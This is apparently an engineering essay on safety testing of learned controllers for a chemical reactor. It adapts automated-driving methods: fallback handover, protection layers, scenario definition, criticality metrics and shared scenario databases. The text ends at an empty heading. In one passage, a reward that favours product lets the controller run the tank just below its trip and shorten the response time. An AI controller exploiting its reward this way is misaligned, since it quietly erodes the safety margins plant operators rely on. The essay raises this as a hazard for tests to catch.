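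The reactor would also need people to restart it after a shutdown, because the learned controller's domain excludes start-up. Each unnecessary shutdown therefore adds risk. A rule that withdraws the controller at the slightest irregularity is cautious only if the response is milder than a shutdown.

### Handing over a reactor in an unfamiliar state

Handing over control can go badly wrong, even though it sounds like the mildest response. Suppose a faulty analyser reading leads the learned controller to overcool the tank, which then stays at 75 °C for an hour. An operator notices and switches the controller off. A fallback PID loop on the coolant valve takes over with a setpoint of 85 °C, while the feed continues at its normal rate.

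At 75 °C the reaction runs at half speed, so about 18% of the feed in the tank is unreacted instead of the usual 10%. The PID loop has no measurement of the unreacted feed. It closes the coolant valve because the tank is 10 °C too cold. The tank warms, the extra feed reacts faster, and in about five and a half minutes the temperature is back at 85 °C. The reactor is then releasing nearly 800 kW instead of its normal 500 kW, and the domain guarantees only 600 kW of cooling at this temperature. Even if the valve opened fully at that moment, the tank might keep warming for several minutes.

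Controller windup makes this worse. A PID loop adds up past errors, and if it keeps adding while another controller controls the valve, the sum grows without affecting anything. After an hour at 10 °C below the setpoint, the sum has grown by 600 °C-minutes. With τᵢ set to 40 minutes, this affects the valve as much as an additional error of 600 ÷ 40 = 15 °C. The loop therefore keeps the coolant restricted after the tank has reached 85 °C, and the valve returns to its usual opening only at around 100 °C. At that temperature, the reactor is only 5 °C below the trip and is releasing about twice its normal heat.

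Engineers prevent this with smooth transfer, also called bumpless transfer. While the learned controller is in charge, the fallback tracks the actual valve position u and keeps resetting its own sum so that its output would match. Leaving out the term for the rate of change, the PID formula gives

sum = τᵢ × (u ÷ K − e)

where K is the loop's gain and e the current error. At handover the valve doesn't jump, and the hour of accumulated error has disappeared. Engineers can also start the fallback with a setpoint of 75 °C and raise it slowly to 85 °C, so that the surplus feed has time to react.

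Smooth transfer, however, starts from the learned controller's last valve position, which may be the reason for the handover. If a failing controller has just shut the coolant valve, a smooth start leaves it shut until the PID loop gradually reopens it. A sudden move to a known safe opening could be better. The choice depends on the state of the tank, so the designer can't make it by looking at the PID loop alone.

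Testers have to start the fallback from the states the plant is in when the learned controller hands over. Starting from a steady 85 °C is an easy test, because the learned controller rarely needs replacing when the plant is steady.

1. Run the learned controller through a set of upsets in the simulator.
2. Interrupt each run when the plant's monitoring would withdraw the controller, and also at arbitrary moments, because operators may switch it off at any time.
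3. Save the complete state, including the unreacted feed, the jacket temperature, the valve positions and the fallback's accumulated sum.
4. Continue from that state with the fallback in charge, and record whether it brings the tank back to 85 °C without a trip.

Interrupting each of 100 upsets at 20 different moments gives 2,000 handovers to test, which is manageable in simulation. But retraining the learned controller changes the states it leaves for the fallback, so the team has to repeat the tests even if the fallback hasn't changed.

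The results should also affect when the learned controller gives up control. Brettin and colleagues propose limiting the domain of a remotely driven vehicle to conditions where a dedicated onboard system can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. For the reactor, if the fallback recovers from 78 °C but not from 75 °C, it has to take over before the tank cools below 78 °C. This limit belongs in the rule for withdrawing the controller, not in the domain, because the tank temperature depends largely on the controller's own actions.

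### Operators as the fallback

In many plants, a person is the final fallback before a trip. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* (Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz, 2022) examines how much of that person's work automation could take over. It defines an automation system as autonomous in a task if the system can finish the task without human help. For individual parts of a plant, it uses Gamer and colleagues' autonomy scale, which runs from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (autonomous operation under all circumstances). In the paper's illustration, a level 5 system controls one unit while a level 3 system and a human operator share the plant-wide control above it.

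A single rating for the whole plant would hide these boundaries, each of which is a point where control might be handed over. If people control the neighbouring units, a simulation of the learned controller also has to include their decisions, which Borghesan and colleagues expect to make testing harder.

Control-room reactions are usually not time-critical, according to Borghesan and colleagues, whereas a driver may have seconds. But they also report that operators handle most abnormal events, such as a tripped unit or a temporary power loss, often with limited time and an incomplete picture of the plant. The paradox of automation is that as automation takes over the ordinary upsets, fewer operators supervise more equipment, practise less and receive only the most critical cases. Kröger and Brettin have a similar worry about remote vehicle operators, who may face a sudden, heavy demand after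 a long period with little to do.

Control may also have to pass from operators to automation, as when operators run a plant remotely and the communication link fails. Borghesan and colleagues suggest either an autonomous system that can take over or an on-site safety system that shuts down or pauses the plant. For the reactor and its water station, the second option brings back all the problems of stopping.

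The difficulty of a handover depends partly on the plant's complexity, which increases with recycle streams, shared utilities, little spare storage, frequent product changes and variable feed. In a conceptual chart, Borghesan and colleagues place an air separation unit within the limit of unattended operation with current technology and a pulp and paper mill beyond it. The chart includes no measurements from plants, so it is a better guide to which features matter than to where that limit lies.

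A plant's owner can also make automation easier by simplifying the plant, for instance by adding buffer storage. On the example reactor, a raised tank with about 3.6 cubic metres of emergency cooling water could remove 500 kW of heat for ten minutes if the water warmed by 20 °C. The tank would help any fallback, human or automatic, and might cost less than improving the learned controller. However, most complexity is there because it saves money or adds flexibility, so simplifying the plant usually means losing some of those benefits.

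Borghesan and colleagues judged in 2022 that the widely used process simulation packages had very limited ability to simulate abnormal operation, which is a problem for the handover tests. A simulator that is accurate around 85 °C may predict the wrong amount of unreacted feed in a cold tank, so the fallback test would start from a state the real reactor would never reach.

### How much of the burden the trip can carry

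If the learned controller and its fallback both fail, the reactor still has its trip, which uses one temperature measurement to decide when to close the feed. This is the strongest argument for demanding less of a learned process controller than of an automated driving system. Engineers call such a safeguard an independent protection layer because it can prevent the accident by itself and doesn't depend on the equipment that caused the upset. Cars can have separate emergency systems too, but no single measurement is enough for them to avoid every crash.

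The calculation uses the demand rate, which is the number of times a year that the process reaches the limit at which the trip must act. Suppose testers estimate this rate from simulated upsets. The reactor loses cooling water 0.2 times a year, and the controller fails to avoid a trip in 30% of the simulated losses. Feed surges occur four times a year, and the controller fails in 1% of the simulated surges.

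demand rate = 0.2 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year

If dangerous upsets occur once in ten years and the trip fails once in 100 demands, there are 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 hazardous events a year, or one in a thousand years. The controller therefore only needs to keep dangerous upsets down to one in ten years, which is far easier to believe and to test than one in a thousand.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, limits how reliable an engineer may assume an ordinary control system to be. If the system's failures can cause upsets, the engineer must assume a dangerous failure rate of at least 0.00001 per hour, or about 0.09 a year, so a demand rate of 0.1 a year is close to the lowest that can be claimed. If the system acts as a safeguard against a fault that started elsewhere, the engineer may credit it with reducing risk by a factor of at most ten, which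 means assuming that it fails at least once in ten demands. The engineer may not take this credit for upsets that the control system itself caused.

These limits are fairly generous to a learned controller, since they don't require anyone to believe it is exceptionally reliable. But they only cap the reliability that developers can claim, and a particular controller may perform much worse. The developers still need evidence that it achieves 0.1.

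Now suppose they retrain it to save energy, and the new version lets half of the feed surges reach the trip. The demand rate becomes 0.2 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.50, or about 2 a year. Multiplying by 0.01 gives roughly 0.02 hazardous events a year, or one every fifty years. The risk is about twenty times as high, although the trip is unchanged.

The multiplication becomes less accurate at this demand rate. IEC 61511 treats a safety function as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year, and above that it uses the frequency of dangerous failures instead of the probability of failure on demand. The reason is easiest to see if the trip's failures are hidden faults that staff find only at a yearly test. If such faults occur λ = 0.02 times a year and last six months on average, the trip is out of action 1% of the time. With D demands a year and a test interval of T years, the more exact result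 is

hazardous events a year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ (DT)]

assuming that staff repair the trip after any failed demand. For D = 0.1 this still gives 0.001. For D = 2 it gives 0.011, a little over half of the simple product. At 20 demands a year the product would be 0.2, which is impossible on these assumptions because only 0.02 faults a year occur. So the simple calculation overstates the damage from frequent demands, but on either calculation the retrained controller has raised the risk more than tenfold.

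The argument from protection layers therefore depends on the controller behaviour it was supposed to excuse. It also requires the trip to be independent of the learned controller. If both close the same feed valve, a stuck valve can disable both, so the reactor needs a separate shut-off valve. The trip must also be sufficient when it works, which it was not with the half-dead catalyst.

A learned controller can weaken the protection without causing any demands. Raising the tank from 85 °C to 103 °C increases conversion from 90% to 97%. If the reward gives a lot of weight to product and little to staying near the setpoint, the controller may learn to run the tank hotter, and it could stay just below the trip for months without causing a demand. If cooling then fails, the tank reaches 105 °C in about 75 seconds instead of nine minutes. Taking 110 °C as the hazardous point, the process safety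 time (the time from the failure to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes) falls from about eleven minutes to about four.

The hotter tank contains less unreacted feed, so the temperature after a successful trip is no higher than before. But an operator who might have noticed the failure and closed the feed within nine minutes has little chance of doing so in 75 seconds. A test that counts only trips will miss this. It should also record how long the controller keeps the tank above, say, 95 °C, and set a limit on that time.

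## What counts as a scenario in a process with memory

The same cooling failure can leave an operator nine minutes or 75 seconds to respond, depending on how hot the learned controller has been running the tank. A test description that contains only the failure is therefore incomplete. Developers of automated driving have defined exactly what a test description must contain, but they wrote their definitions for events that last a few seconds.

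### Scenes, scenarios and levels of detail

A scene is a snapshot of everything relevant at one moment, including the vehicle under test, its surroundings and the relationships between them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes. In an example from ISO's vocabulary standard, the scenario starts when a pedestrian steps into the road, and the car should stop and wait until the pedestrian has crossed.

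ISO calls an entity static if it doesn't change during the scenario and dynamic if it does. A tree is normally static, but it is dynamic in a test of how the car responds to a falling tree. By the same rule, fouling in the reactor's jacket is static in a one-hour test and dynamic in a test that covers a whole summer.

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed the functional, logical and concrete levels in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* because the stages of development place conflicting demands on scenarios. Experts looking for hazards need plain words, engineers who set technical requirements need measurable ranges in a formal notation, and testers need exact values so that someone else can repeat the test. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) adds that a scenario becomes a test case only when it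 has pass and fail criteria.

A partial loss of coolant on the example reactor might have this functional description: the reactor is running steadily at full production, with some fouling in its jacket, when the cooling-water supply weakens and can no longer remove all the heat. The other two levels, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
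|---|---|---|
| Tank temperature at the start | 80–90 °C | 85 °C |
| Cooling left after the failure | 200–450 kW | 250 kW |
| Time over which the cooling falls | 0–10 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Heat transfer compared with a clean jacket | 75–100% | 80% |
| Cooling-water temperature | 10–30 °C | 10 °C |
| Catalyst activity | 70–100% | 100% |
| Unreacted feed in the tank | 5–20% | 10% |
| Operator's response after the alarm | 5–30 minutes, or none | None |

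Picking each value independently from the middle column will sometimes produce an impossible combination. A jacket at 75% with water at 30 °C removes only 495 kW, so that reactor could not have been running steadily at full production before the failure. The logical scenario needs a condition that links the two rows.

Menzel and colleagues' definition allows such conditions, but *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners have not adopted them and that the widely used format OpenSCENARIO XML therefore does not include them. Road testers can perhaps manage without them because a vehicle's starting speed and the rainfall are fairly independent, but a reactor's starting values depend on each other through the process.

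The row for unreacted feed is the most awkward because the value depends on earlier temperatures as well as the current one. With fresh catalyst and a steady 85 °C, the tank always contains 10% unreacted feed. It can contain 18% at 85 °C, but only shortly after a colder spell. To test the higher value, a tester should simulate the colder spell first and start the test from the resulting state.

### Layers for a road and layers for a plant

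Testers can only vary conditions that somebody has listed. PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving, sorted these conditions into layers, and *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended this layered model to cities.

1. The road network, with its markings, signs and traffic lights
2. Roadside structures such as buildings, trees and guardrails
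3. Temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks
4. Dynamic objects, which include vehicles, pedestrians and anything else that can move
5. Weather, light and the condition of the road surface
6. Digital information, such as radio messages between vehicles and the current colour of a traffic light

Nothing in layers 1 to 3 changes during a scenario. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands, layer 4 while it falls, and layer 3 once it lies across the road. The model mainly describes short periods, so this rule rarely causes problems.

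Jacket fouling would fit in layer 3, which holds changes that nobody watched happening and that stay constant throughout the scenario. It is less clear how long a change can last and still be temporary. Scholtes and colleagues looked for an upper limit in German rules on roadworks, road markings and temporary buildings, found periods from one day to 180 days, and recommended deciding case by case. For a plant, it is probably simpler to drop the category and record how fast each item changes. A plant description needs roughly these layers:

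| Layer | On the example reactor | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Jacket fouling, valve wear, stirrer | Over months, or at once if a part breaks |
| Materials | Feed strength, tank contents and temperature, catalyst activity | Over minutes to months |
| Utilities | Cooling-water flow and temperature, electricity | Within seconds, or with the seasons |
| Instruments | True and displayed values, measurement delays, values stored in the controllers | Within seconds, or slowly through drift |
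| People | Production target, response to alarms, switching the controller off | Over minutes |
| Weather | Air temperature, rain | Over hours to seasons |

The materials layer includes the tank's temperature and unreacted feed because a scenario has to specify the state the process starts in, whether or not the controller is responsible for it. The operational design domain left out these two variables because the controller influences them, and a domain defines only the conditions in which the controller has to perform well.

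The instruments layer uses an idea from the digital layer. If a radio message reports a traffic jam that does not exist, Scholtes and colleagues include both the message and the true state of the road. A plant scenario should likewise give both values when a thermometer shows 85 °C in a tank that is at 88 °C.

Road testers have concentrated on the fast layers. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles on generating driving scenarios and found that most of the attention went to dynamic objects. A plant tester with the same habits would vary pump failures and leave fouling and the catalyst at their default values.

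### Two reactors with the same readings

Those default values can hide a loss of cooling capacity. Suppose the cooling water is at 10 °C. With a clean jacket and the coolant valve fully open, the reactor can shed 900 kW of heat at 85 °C. Once fouling has cut heat transfer to 60% of its clean value, it can shed only 540 kW.

Now the plant raises production, and the heat release goes from 500 to 550 kW. With the clean jacket, the controller opens the coolant valve a little further and still has 350 kW of cooling in reserve. With the fouled jacket, the reaction produces 10 kW more than full cooling can remove, so the coolant valve alone cannot hold the tank at 85 °C and the controller has to cut the feed again.

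If it doesn't, the simple reactor model from the earlier sections predicts that the fouled tank will warm to about 88 °C and settle there, because a hotter tank loses more heat to the jacket. The controller then has no cooling left for the next disturbance. If the water then warms from 10 to 15 °C, the tank settles at about 96 °C. The same two disturbances leave the clean reactor at 85 °C with 290 kW of cooling to spare.

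Before the feed rise, both reactors have the same temperature, level and feed. The visible difference is that the fouled reactor already uses 93% of its cooling capacity, while the clean one uses 56%. The fouling took weeks or months to build up, so a scenario that begins with the feed rise has to include it in the starting state.

A jacket at 60% is outside the reactor's domain, so the learned controller should no longer be in control, although the fallback controller would face the same problem. The effect also occurs inside the domain. Cooling of 900 kW can easily handle a surge to 620 kW, but at the domain's minimum of 600 kW, coolant alone cannot.

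### When the starting state is complete

The mathematics of driving scenarios provides a way to check whether a starting state is complete. Neurohr and colleagues describe a test as a starting scene S and a model φ that calculates the scene after any length of time. They require that

φ(t₂, φ(t₁, S)) = φ(t₁ + t₂, S)

Running the model for ten minutes, stopping, and running it for another fifty must give the same result as running it for an hour. This works only if the scene at ten minutes contains everything from the past that still affects the result.

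An engineer can check whether a scenario lists enough values by saving those values during a reactor simulation, restarting from them and comparing the result with an uninterrupted run. If the scenario lists only temperature, level and valve positions, the two runs will often diverge after an upset, because the restarted run uses an assumed amount of unreacted feed.

The list must also cover the controller's initial state. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling* (Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) includes the initial state of the system under test in its description of a scenario. In the paper's example, this state can be as simple as the car's speed. If a learned process controller uses the last thirty minutes of measurements, its initial state must include those measurements.

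Plant records often lack some of the values needed to identify a scenario. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers assign recorded motorway drives to logical scenarios by checking whether the recorded values lie within each scenario's ranges. Speeds and distances on a motorway are visible, but if nobody measured the unreacted feed or the catalyst activity before a reactor upset, an engineer can't tell which concrete scenario the plant went through and has to estimate the missing values or try several.

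### Slow causes, delays and recycle streams

The learned controller can hide a slow change in the plant. As the jacket fouls, the controller opens the coolant valve a little further each week, and the temperature stays at 85 °C. A temperature alarm gives no warning until the valve is fully open. Simulating the five months it takes to reach that state would take a lot of computing time, so a tester can usually start the simulation with the fouling already set. This shortcut is safe only for properties that don't depend much on how the controller behaved over those months. If a new controller fouls the jacket faster than the old one, tests that start from the plant's typical condition under the old controller are too easy.

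A delay also adds to the starting state. Suppose the feed takes ten minutes to travel through a pipe from the storage tank to the reactor. If a stronger batch entered the pipe eight minutes before the test began, it will reach the reactor two minutes into the test, whatever the controller does. The scenario therefore has to include the contents of the pipe. It also has to include any delayed measurements, because the controller keeps receiving old values for a while after the process changes.

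Recycle streams make the process's memory much longer. The example reactor has none, but many plants separate unreacted feed from the product and send it back to the reactor. An upset that leaves extra feed unreacted in the afternoon can then cause a feed surge in the evening, after the operators have recorded the event as finished.

Impurities can also accumulate in the loop. Suppose the plant removes 5% of the recycled stream on each pass and returns the rest. An impurity that doesn't react will build up to 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times the amount that enters with fresh feed during one pass. If a pass takes three hours, the impurity will take about 60 hours to reach roughly two-thirds of that level. A one-hour simulation that begins when a new feed supplier starts deliveries would show almost none of this buildup.

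Some upsets have no obvious beginning. Suppose the jacket fouls for five months, a week of warm weather follows, an operator raises production on Friday afternoon, and the tank reaches its trip that evening. In ISO's pedestrian example, everyone can agree when the scenario starts. For the reactor, an engineer who starts the simulation on Friday afternoon with default values will probably find that the production increase was harmless, and may then blame the controller. Starting five months earlier would require an enormous simulation.

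A workable rule is to start the scenario as late as possible, provided the starting state includes everything earlier events left behind. In this example, the engineer can begin on Friday with a fouled jacket and warm water. The test should continue for at least three hours after the last disturbance, because feed spends an hour in the example reactor on average and about 5% of the original contents remain after three hours (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). It should continue much longer if the plant has a recycle stream.

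### Measuring how close the reactor came to harm

A pass or fail result does not distinguish a tank that peaked at 104 °C from one that never left 85 °C if neither reached the trip temperature. Driving engineers use criticality metrics to make this kind of distinction. According to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the most used is time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972.

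*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines time to collision as the shortest time until two road users collide, given a prediction of how they will move. If the predicted paths never meet, the value is infinite. The van from the first section is 20 metres ahead of the automated car, which is travelling 5 m/s faster. If both keep their speed, the time to collision is 20 ÷ 5 = 4 seconds. If the van brakes at 3 m/s² and the car doesn't react, it is about 2.3 seconds. The metric therefore depends heavily on the prediction.

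The nearest measure in a plant is the process safety time from the previous section. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, first estimate it with a simple formula:

process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the start) ÷ rate of change

Analysts estimate how long operators have to respond, counting from when the process variable reaches the alarm set point. They then check the estimate with a dynamic simulation, because the rate of change is rarely constant.

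The concrete scenario from the table shows why the check is necessary. Cooling falls to 250 kW while the reaction releases 500 kW. If the heat release stays constant, the tank gains 250 kW, and 20 °C of warming takes

20 °C × 20 MJ/°C ÷ 250 kW = 1,600 seconds

so the tank reaches the 105 °C trip in about 27 minutes. But if the heat release doubles every 10 °C, as in the previous section, the cooling stays at 250 kW and the reactant doesn't run out, the temperature T follows

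20,000 × dT/dt = 500 × 2^((T − 85)/10) − 250

with heat in kilowatts and time in seconds. Solving this for the time needed to reach a temperature T gives

t = 1,154 × ln(2 − 2^(−(T − 85)/10))

At 105 °C this is 1,154 × ln 1.75 = 646 seconds, or about 11 minutes. The formula also wrongly predicts an infinite temperature after 800 seconds, by which time a real tank would have used up most of its reactant. Accounting for the reactant with the same model as in the earlier sections gives about 17 minutes.

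Strictly speaking, these figures are times to trip. The trade journal PTQ, in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), distinguishes the time to trip from the process safety time, which runs until the plant reaches its design limit. The difference between them is the time the safety system has to act. The table uses 110 °C as the design limit and adds an alarm at 95 °C.

| Assumption | Failure to trip | Failure to 110 °C | Alarm to 110 °C |
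|---|---|---|---|
| Constant heat release | 27 min | 33 min | 20 min |
| Doubling every 10 °C, reactant not used up | 11 min | 12 min | 4 min |
| Doubling every 10 °C, reactant used up | 17 min | 21 min | 12 min |

Under the middle assumption, the tank goes from the trip point to the limit in 47 seconds, so a slow feed valve could close too late.

The last column shows whether the plant can rely on its operators. Akintoye and Harrow cite guidance that operators need at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. The reactor barely allows this if its heat release is constant, and clearly does not under the other assumptions. In Akintoye and Harrow's own case, a xylene column, all three simulated failures left much less time than the guidance recommends, so they concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective safety layer against any of them.

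Hazard studies often leave out this kind of calculation. *Novel Method for the Determination of Process Safety Time*, which applies dynamic simulation to a runaway in an industrial reactor, says that the usual hazard-analysis techniques neglect time because few easily available tools can simulate it. The consultancy Kenexis reports, on a page for its *Functional Safety Podcast*, that the IEC 61511 committee is replacing the term "process safety time" with "maximum equipment response time" because practitioners use the old term so inconsistently.

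A simulator can recalculate the time to collision at every moment of a run and report the lowest value, but engineers normally calculate process safety time once, at the design stage, for a failure that begins in a normal state. For a learned controller, it would be more useful to calculate process safety time continuously, as the time the tank would take to reach 110 °C if cooling fell to 250 kW at that moment. Engineers could then use the lowest value in a run to identify a controller that operates too close to the trip, even if no failure occurs during that run.

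Driving also has a metric called time to brake, the time left before the vehicle must start braking to avoid a collision. On the reactor, this would be the time left before closing the feed can no longer keep the tank below 110 °C. It depends on the amount of unreacted feed in the tank as well as the temperature. When the reactor with half-dead catalyst lost all its cooling in the previous section, this time ran out before the tank reached the trip temperature.

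### Why replaying a recorded upset is not a test

If a plant has years of recorded upsets, an engineer could feed the old measurements to a new controller and see what it does. This counts as a test only if the record shows what would have happened with the new controller in charge.

Neurohr and colleagues distinguish a scenario after execution, which is a complete history, from one before execution, which gives the starting scene and leaves the behaviour open. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a collection of driving scenarios taken from recorded traffic, likewise treats the outcome of a concrete scenario as hypothetical, because the scenario doesn't specify how the tested car will behave. A recording has only one outcome and includes the decisions of whoever was in control at the time.

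Other road users choose how to respond to a car. In a typical replay, the simulator recalculates the tested car's position from the car's own decisions but moves everyone else along their recorded paths. This is reasonable as long as the others would have done the same thing. If the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind may drive straight through it, because it keeps to its recorded path. In a four-second cut-in, the others may not have had time to respond differently.

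A process responds physically to a control change, and it starts at once. Suppose the new controller opens the coolant valve further than the old one did and removes an extra 50 kW. The real tank would cool by 0.15 °C a minute relative to the recording, and faster once the reaction slowed. After ten minutes, the recorded temperature would be at least 1.5 °C too high. The new controller would react to this false reading by adding still more coolant, and the recorded temperature wouldn't respond to that either.

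Replaying recorded process measurements is not a valid test of the outcome whenever the new controller moves a valve differently, because the physical process would then respond differently, even if no operator intervened. In driving, the physical response is mostly the tested car's own motion, which the simulator already recalculates, but in the reactor it includes nearly everything the controller measures.

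The remedy is closed-loop testing, in which the controller's actions change a simulated process and the controller receives the new measurements. Engineers can still replay recordings of conditions that the controller can't influence, such as the air temperature, the cooling-water temperature and the strength of the feed, while the simulator calculates the state of the tank.

Replay without a simulator is still useful for checking the controller's first move. An engineer can look for an absurd response to a recorded coolant failure before running a simulation. When Yokogawa's engineers compared their controller with past operating records from the distillation column, they could see what it would have done when a problem began, but not how the column would have responded.

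Operators, like road users, choose how to respond, so a simulator of the tank can't show how they would react to a new controller. Their recorded actions were responses to the old controls. Records from the years of manual operation, for instance, couldn't have included the operators' phone calls about switching off Yokogawa's controller. Testers can't predict such decisions the way they can predict a temperature, but they can include a range of operator behaviour in the logical scenario, from no response to switching the controller off at the worst possible moment.

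## Scenario databases and the shortage of comparable plants

A logical scenario needs ranges, such as 200 to 450 kW of cooling left after a failure. The best evidence for these ranges on a real reactor would be records of many cooling failures. The records would also show the exposure, which is how often such a failure occurs in operation. Developers of automated driving keep similar records in scenario databases, which several organisations often share.

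### From recorded traffic to stored scenarios

Much of the material comes from vehicles that record their surroundings in ordinary traffic. Drones and roadside cameras also record traffic, and an analyst can treat each vehicle in their footage in turn as the one under test. Tenbrock, Koenig and colleagues (2021) also mention accident databases, field tests and driving-simulator studies. Crash reports cover serious outcomes but little ordinary driving, so they complement the recordings. Experts add unrecorded situations that they consider realistic, and software generates variants by changing the values in a scenario.

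People can't sort this much data by hand. *scenario.center* (2024), which proposes a database for urban traffic, therefore calls for automatic processing. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a two-step method. Software first tags the data, for example with "lane change" for as long as a vehicle is changing lanes. It then searches for combinations of tags. To find cut-ins, it could look for a vehicle that changes lanes and ends up just ahead of the recording car.

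*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps for StreetWise, the database of the Dutch research organisation TNO. StreetWise uses lists of detected objects, with their positions and speeds, instead of raw sensor signals. The lists need about a hundredth of the storage and don't depend on the make of sensor. The software reduces each scenario to a few parameters, such as the highest sideways speed during a lane change, and estimates the distribution of each parameter's values. One stretch of driving can belong to several categories. When another vehicle overtakes a car in a tunnel, for example, the car is in both a tunnel scenario and an overtaking scenario, and a cut-in may follow.

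To exchange scenarios, developers need a common file format. ASAM's OpenSCENARIO describes what the road users do, and its companion OpenDRIVE describes the road. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) adds difficult conditions, as limits on parameters, to a commercial tool that supports both formats. Heavy snow, for instance, limits visibility to 500 metres. If a tester combines snow with night-time, the tool applies the stricter of the two limits on light. A plant database could store jacket fouling in the same way, as heat transfer of at most 75% of the clean value. But process control seems to have no widely used counterpart to OpenSCENARIO, so two plants would first have to agree on how to record an upset.

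### Safety Pool, StreetWise and SUNRISE

Safety Pool, managed by a research group at the University of Warwick, is the world's largest public scenario database for automated driving, according to the university's *Test Scenario* page. By January 2023 it held more than 250,000 scenarios and more than 500 organisations had enrolled, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International (2023). Companies earn credit by submitting scenarios, which are scored for how distinctive and valid they are, and can use that credit to access other companies' scenarios.

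Besides collecting scenarios in StreetWise, TNO processes clients' own driving data and lets users download statistics and test scenarios through a web interface. In 2024 the StreetWise software could automatically recognise scenarios from dozens of categories. TNO's researchers had described more, including 67 in a single catalogue, but had not yet automated the detection of many of them.

The European research project SUNRISE designed a framework that connects scenario databases run by others, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service. The framework therefore has no scenario count of its own. A user sends one query to all the connected databases, then assigns the selected scenarios to simulation or physical tests.

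The size of a scenario database is a poor measure of risk. Safety Pool rewards distinctive scenarios, and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that many of Safety Pool's scenarios are meant to find failures in vehicles. A strange cut-in might therefore appear in a hundred versions while ordinary motorway driving hardly appears. This helps testers find weaknesses, but to estimate exposure they need continuous recordings of known length.

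### Calculating with exposure

In StreetWise, the exposure of a category is the expected number of occurrences per hour of driving. De Gelder and colleagues calculate the risk of that category roughly as follows:

risk = exposure × average of (crash × probability of injury)

"Crash" is 1 if the simulated vehicle crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The average is taken over all scenarios in the category, with more weight on the more likely ones. The reactor's demand rate had the same form. It was 0.2 cooling losses a year times the 30% of losses in which the controller fails to avoid a trip. If two categories overlap, adding their risks counts some scenarios twice, but the sum is still an upper bound on the total risk.

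Exposure also helps to settle which values a developer should reasonably have foreseen. De Gelder and colleagues choose a limit on how often a parameter may fall outside the tested range, and solve

exposure × probability of a value outside the range = limit

Suppose the reactor's owner accepts one cooling loss every 1,000 years that is worse than any tested. If the reactor has 0.2 cooling losses a year, the fraction worse than any tested can be at most 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005, so the tests must cover all but the worst one in 200. But a plant with 20 years of records has probably had about four losses, far too few to estimate how severe the worst one in 200 would be.

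Common driving situations need much less recording time. In TNO's adaptive cruise control example, 20 to 60 hours of data gave estimates of collision risk for three common categories, and the uncertainty fell as the hours increased. By contrast, the example reactor has about a 1 in 730 chance of losing its cooling in any given 60 hours.

Four losses in 20 years also leave the exposure very uncertain. The usual statistical model for rare independent events gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.5 losses a year. With the other figures in the earlier calculation unchanged, the reactor's demand rate could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.19 a year, instead of 0.1.

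Fifty reactors with the same true rate would record about 200 losses in 20 years, which narrows the interval to between 0.17 and 0.23 a year. Developers of automated driving systems pool their data for the same reason. De Gelder and colleagues say that new scenarios still appear after millions of kilometres, and that no single organisation can collect enough data for a domain covering several EU countries.

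### Why plants are harder to pool

Pooling scenarios makes sense in driving because many vehicles encounter the same kinds of situation. Developers can describe these situations without describing the vehicle, and can use recordings to see how often they occur. These conditions hold only partly for process plants.

Suppose a second reactor releases the same 500 kW of heat as the example reactor but holds twice as much liquid. If both lose half of their cooling and the heat release stays constant, the example reactor warms by 0.75 °C a minute and the larger one by half that. A temperature curve recorded at one therefore cannot serve as a scenario for the other, but the event that caused it may still be useful. An engineer at either plant could simulate "cooling-water flow fell to 40% within two minutes and recovered after 35 minutes".

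A shared database works for disturbances from outside the plant, such as power dips, weather and changes in a shared supplier's feed. It works much less well for fouling and catalyst ageing, which depend on the plant's materials and on how earlier controllers ran it. The example reactor's worst cases combined an outside event with one of these slow changes, so a shared database would supply only the outside event in each scenario.

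Pooling also gives a misleading exposure if the plants differ. If half of the 50 reactors have a spare cooling pump and lose cooling 0.05 times a year, while the other half have no spare and lose it 0.35 times, the average is still 0.2 and the interval is still narrow, but the figure is wrong for every reactor. De Gelder and colleagues similarly warn that driving data recorded in different ways or conditions have different distributions, so simply merging them gives inaccurate statistics. An engineer could split the reactors by pump arrangement, but each group would then have fewer records.

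Confidentiality is easier to protect in driving data than in plant records. TNO's software removes information about the recording vehicle and the people around it before storing a scenario. According to Automotive World, Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the truck maker Daimler Truck, analyses its own driving data with StreetWise and obtains statistics while the original scenarios stay classified. In plant records, the feed rate, temperatures and timing of an upset may reveal a company's process, and if only three plants make a product, removing the owner's name hides very little.

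Process companies do share some data. Since the 1980s, oil companies have pooled equipment failure records in a project called OREDA. An engineer can use such records to estimate how often a cooling pump fails. The records don't contain the sequence of temperatures, valve movements and operator decisions that followed a failure.

### The upsets that operators prevented

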